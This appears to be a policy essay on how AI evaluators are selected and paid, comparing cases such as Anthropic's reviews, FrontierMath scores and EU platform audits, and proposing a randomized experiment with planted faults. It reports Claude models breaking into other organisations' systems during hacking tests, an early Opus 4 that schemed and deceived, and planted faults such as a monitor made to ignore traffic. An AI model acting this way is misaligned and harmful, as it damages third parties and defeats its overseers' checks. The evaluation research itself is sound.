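*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with two reviews, one by METR and one by two Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. METR received a draft of the employees' review near the start of its work, which makes it harder to compare how insiders and outsiders read the same text. If both reviews raised the same problem, METR might have found it independently or might have read about it in the draft. Anthropic could have kept the reviews separate until both were finished, but METR would then have had less to work with.

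In a clearer case, an outside evaluation helped Anthropic find a security incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests, after a configuration error connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the first scan had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

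Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious, but it relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of Claude models.

The fourth incident came to light because METR's request made Anthropic assemble the records again, not because METR discovered it. Any evaluator that asked for the same transcripts would probably have had the same effect, so the episode supports having an outside evaluator but provides little evidence about who should choose it.

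### New York's hiring-algorithm law

Under New York City law, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias, and must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. State auditors examined the same 32 companies the city had reviewed. The city had found one case of non-compliance, while the state found at least 17 potential cases.

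If all 17 were violations and included the one the city found, the city had detected about 6% of them. Some may not have been violations, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and a reviewer can't easily tell from an employer's website whether a tool does that. But even if only five were violations, including the one the city found, the city would have missed four.

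The companies neither chose nor paid either reviewer, so a desire for their business can't explain the city's low count. The low count also shows that a public evaluator may not be thorough. The department may have lacked expertise, or it may have been reluctant to find violations that it would then have to pursue.

The state's auditors differed from the city's in other ways. They examined the companies second, so they knew the city's conclusions. They were also judging the city's performance, which gave them a reason to look hard for cases it had missed and to count doubtful ones. In a fairer comparison, both teams would have examined the companies at the same time, without seeing each other's results, and a third team would have decided which potential violations were real.

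### Different versions of the same model

Evaluators can get very different results when they test different versions of a model. The best-known case involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model it had not yet released, had solved just over 25% of the problems. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%.

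The difference between OpenAI's and Epoch's results may have reasons other than exaggeration by OpenAI. The released o3 differed from the model OpenAI had tested in December, because OpenAI had adjusted it for everyday use and speed. OpenAI had also used a lot of computing power in its test, and Epoch thought that OpenAI's software for running the model might have been better than its own.

The problems differed too. Epoch used a newer set of 290, while OpenAI may have used an older set of 180. A score of 25% on the older set means about 45 correct answers. If the newer set included all 180 older problems, the same model run the same way would have got at least those 45 right out of 290, or about 16%, even if it had failed every added problem. Harder problems alone therefore couldn't explain a drop to 10%. The rest of the gap must have come from the model, computing power, software or chance.

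OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which Epoch did not make clear to the public until after the December announcement. Epoch nevertheless published a score less than half of OpenAI's. That is the opposite of what a conflict of interest would lead one to expect, though the case is weak evidence about such conflicts.

Differences between model versions also explain an apparent disagreement about Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research tested an early version in 2025 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it. METR later judged that the released model posed a low risk of sabotage. Anthropic had kept training the model between the two assessments, so the verdicts alone do not show that Apollo was the stricter evaluator. METR had also asked what had been done about the deceptive behaviour in early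 versions and had received permission to discuss Apollo's observations with Apollo.

### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act should be a better source of comparisons, because several firms audit companies under the same law. The largest online platforms and search engines must each hire and pay an independent auditor every year. The audits cover the risks from recommendation algorithms, among other things, and each ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit.

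But each platform hires its own auditor. In the first round of audits, for example, EY audited Google and Meta, while KPMG audited TikTok. If one firm gives more negative opinions than another, nobody can tell from the opinions alone whether it is stricter or its clients comply less well.

When a platform changes auditors, comparing the two auditors' reports is somewhat more informative, because much about the platform stays the same. But its practices may have changed during the year, and it may have replaced the first auditor for giving a harsh opinion. Regulators could get much better evidence by choosing a few obligations at random for each platform and having a second firm audit them for the same period. That would cost far less than a second full audit and would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat.

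### How seldom reports explain the choice

Evaluation reports rarely explain how each evaluator was chosen, which makes it harder to compare evaluators across many reports. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between October 2023 and February 2025. They scored each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information) on nine aspects of disclosure. One aspect, integrity, covered how the evaluators were selected and paid.

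Integrity had the lowest average of the nine, at 0.15. Seventeen reports scored 0, three scored 1, and none scored 2. The three were developers' accounts of their own models, one from Cohere and two from Google. All seven reports by Apollo, METR and government institutes scored 0, although readers of these reports had the most reason to ask who had picked the evaluator.

Disclosure of access and resources scored next worst, averaging 0.35. Twelve of the reports gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their record of previous evaluations.

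These scores measure what reports disclose, not how good the evaluations were. A report could score 0 on integrity even if an impartial body had chosen the evaluator. Researchers had also given report authors limited guidance. Of the 25 earlier papers on evaluation and transparency that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, 14 didn't mention evaluator selection or payment.

Practice has improved since February 2025. METR's October 2026 review, for example, states when Anthropic engaged METR, what evidence METR saw, and what power Anthropic had over the text. Reports could also list the other evaluators the developer considered and why it rejected them. If enough reports did this, researchers could check whether developers tend to pass over evaluators who have recently been critical.

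### A better test

Even perfect disclosure would leave researchers comparing evaluators who had examined different things. An experiment could avoid this by giving two randomly chosen evaluators the same model and the same access, and checking their reports against faults that somebody had deliberately planted. It could work as follows:

1. An administrator who works for neither side draws up a list of qualified evaluators. Each developer's managers secretly rank them in order of preference, and so does a committee of its independent directors.
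2. For each model, the administrator draws two evaluators at random. Each evaluator offers two possible teams with different leads, and another draw decides which one does the work.
3. A coin toss decides which of the two depends on the developer for its next contract. The administrator decides on the other's. A second toss decides which evaluator the developer pays directly, while the other gets the same fee from a pooled fund.
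4. Both receive the same version of the model, the same records, computing power and time, and the same right to interview staff. They don't communicate with each other.
5. A separate team plants about 20 faults of varying difficulty in a copy of the developer's systems and documents.
6. Each evaluator records what it finds as it goes along, in a log that only the administrator can read, and then writes its report.
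7. A third evaluator back-checks a random fifth of the findings, including some of the conclusions that there was no problem.

The planted faults could imitate real ones. The planting team could make a monitor ignore one kind of traffic, as at Anthropic, or hide an incident in transcripts where a quick search would miss it. It could put a miscounted survey answer into a draft risk report, or train a model to misbehave in rare circumstances. That misbehaviour would have to be subtle. In its 2025 review, METR was unimpressed that auditors had caught deliberately misaligned models, because those models' odd behaviour was broad and easy to trigger, and real misalignment might be much harder to notice.

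The log makes it possible to measure each of DeAngelo's two probabilities separately. Suppose two evaluators each log 14 of the 20 faults, but the first reports 13 of them and the second reports nine. Both detected 70% of the faults, but the first disclosed 93% of what it found and the second 64%. If evaluators whose next contract depended on the developer repeatedly disclosed a smaller share of what they found, dependence would be making them hold findings back. If they logged fewer faults in the first place, they would be searching less hard or interpreting evidence more generously, perhaps without realising it.

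The experiment would need about ten models to detect a difference of 20 percentage points between two groups in the share of faults reported, and about 40 to detect a difference of ten points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16p(1 − p) ÷ d² observations, where p is the average share of faults reported. With p at 50% and a difference of 20 points, that is 100 faults per group. Faults in the same evaluation aren't independent, since a good team will tend to find more of all of them, and even a modest allowance for this roughly doubles the number to 200. At 20 faults per evaluation, that would take about ten models.

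An effect as large as the 23 points found in Gujarat should therefore be detectable within a year if several developers took part. A smaller effect could take years to detect unless the administrator also used older models.

The results would bear on each of the rival views:

| View | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should choose | Evaluators that managers ranked highly report more faults than the rest | Those evaluators report fewer faults |
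| A board committee should choose | The committee's favourites report more faults than the managers' favourites | The two rankings barely differ, or the committee's favourites miss more |
| Licensing is enough | Qualified evaluators all score about the same | Scores vary widely, and managers prefer the low scorers |
| A third party should assign evaluators | Evaluators report less when the developer controls their next contract, or managers prefer low scorers | Managers prefer high scorers, and control of the next contract makes no difference |
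| Developers shouldn't pay | Evaluators report less when the developer pays them directly | The source of the fee makes no difference |
| The lead matters most | Teams from one organisation differ as much as teams from different ones | Teams from one organisation score alike |
| Access matters most | Both evaluators miss the same faults, then find them in a second round with wider access | Evaluators with the same access get very different results |

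More than one view could be partly right. Managers might prefer skilled evaluators but also make them less frank by controlling whether their contracts are renewed. In that case, the best arrangement might let developers nominate evaluators but have someone else decide whether to renew their contracts.

False alarms would also have to count against an evaluator, or one could do well by reporting everything that looked odd. The administrator would check any reported fault that wasn't on the list of planted faults, since it might be a real problem nobody knew about.

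The hardest part would be making the pressure realistic. An evaluator has little reason to hide a fault it knows is fake, and a developer won't resent a report of one. So evaluators and managers mustn't know which faults are planted, and the administrator would have to remove those faults from the report before anyone published it. A few of the developer's engineers would need to know which faults were planted, so that nobody changed a live safety system because of a fake problem. The logs could also distort the results, because an evaluator may be more honest than usual if it expects someone to compare its log with its report. Checking the evaluators' automatic test records would show whether they had seen problems they didn't log.

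The experiment also couldn't include a real catastrophe or establish how likely one is. Two evaluators might both find all 20 faults and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release. But the administrator could ask both for the probability of a catastrophe and check whether the evaluator that depended on the developer consistently gave lower estimates.

Developers would have to agree to all this unless a law required it, and those most worried about the result could refuse. A much smaller version would need only a risk report with some planted errors and two reviewers, one chosen by the company and one by an independent body. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could use its power to request reviews for this, though the Trust had not used that power for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.
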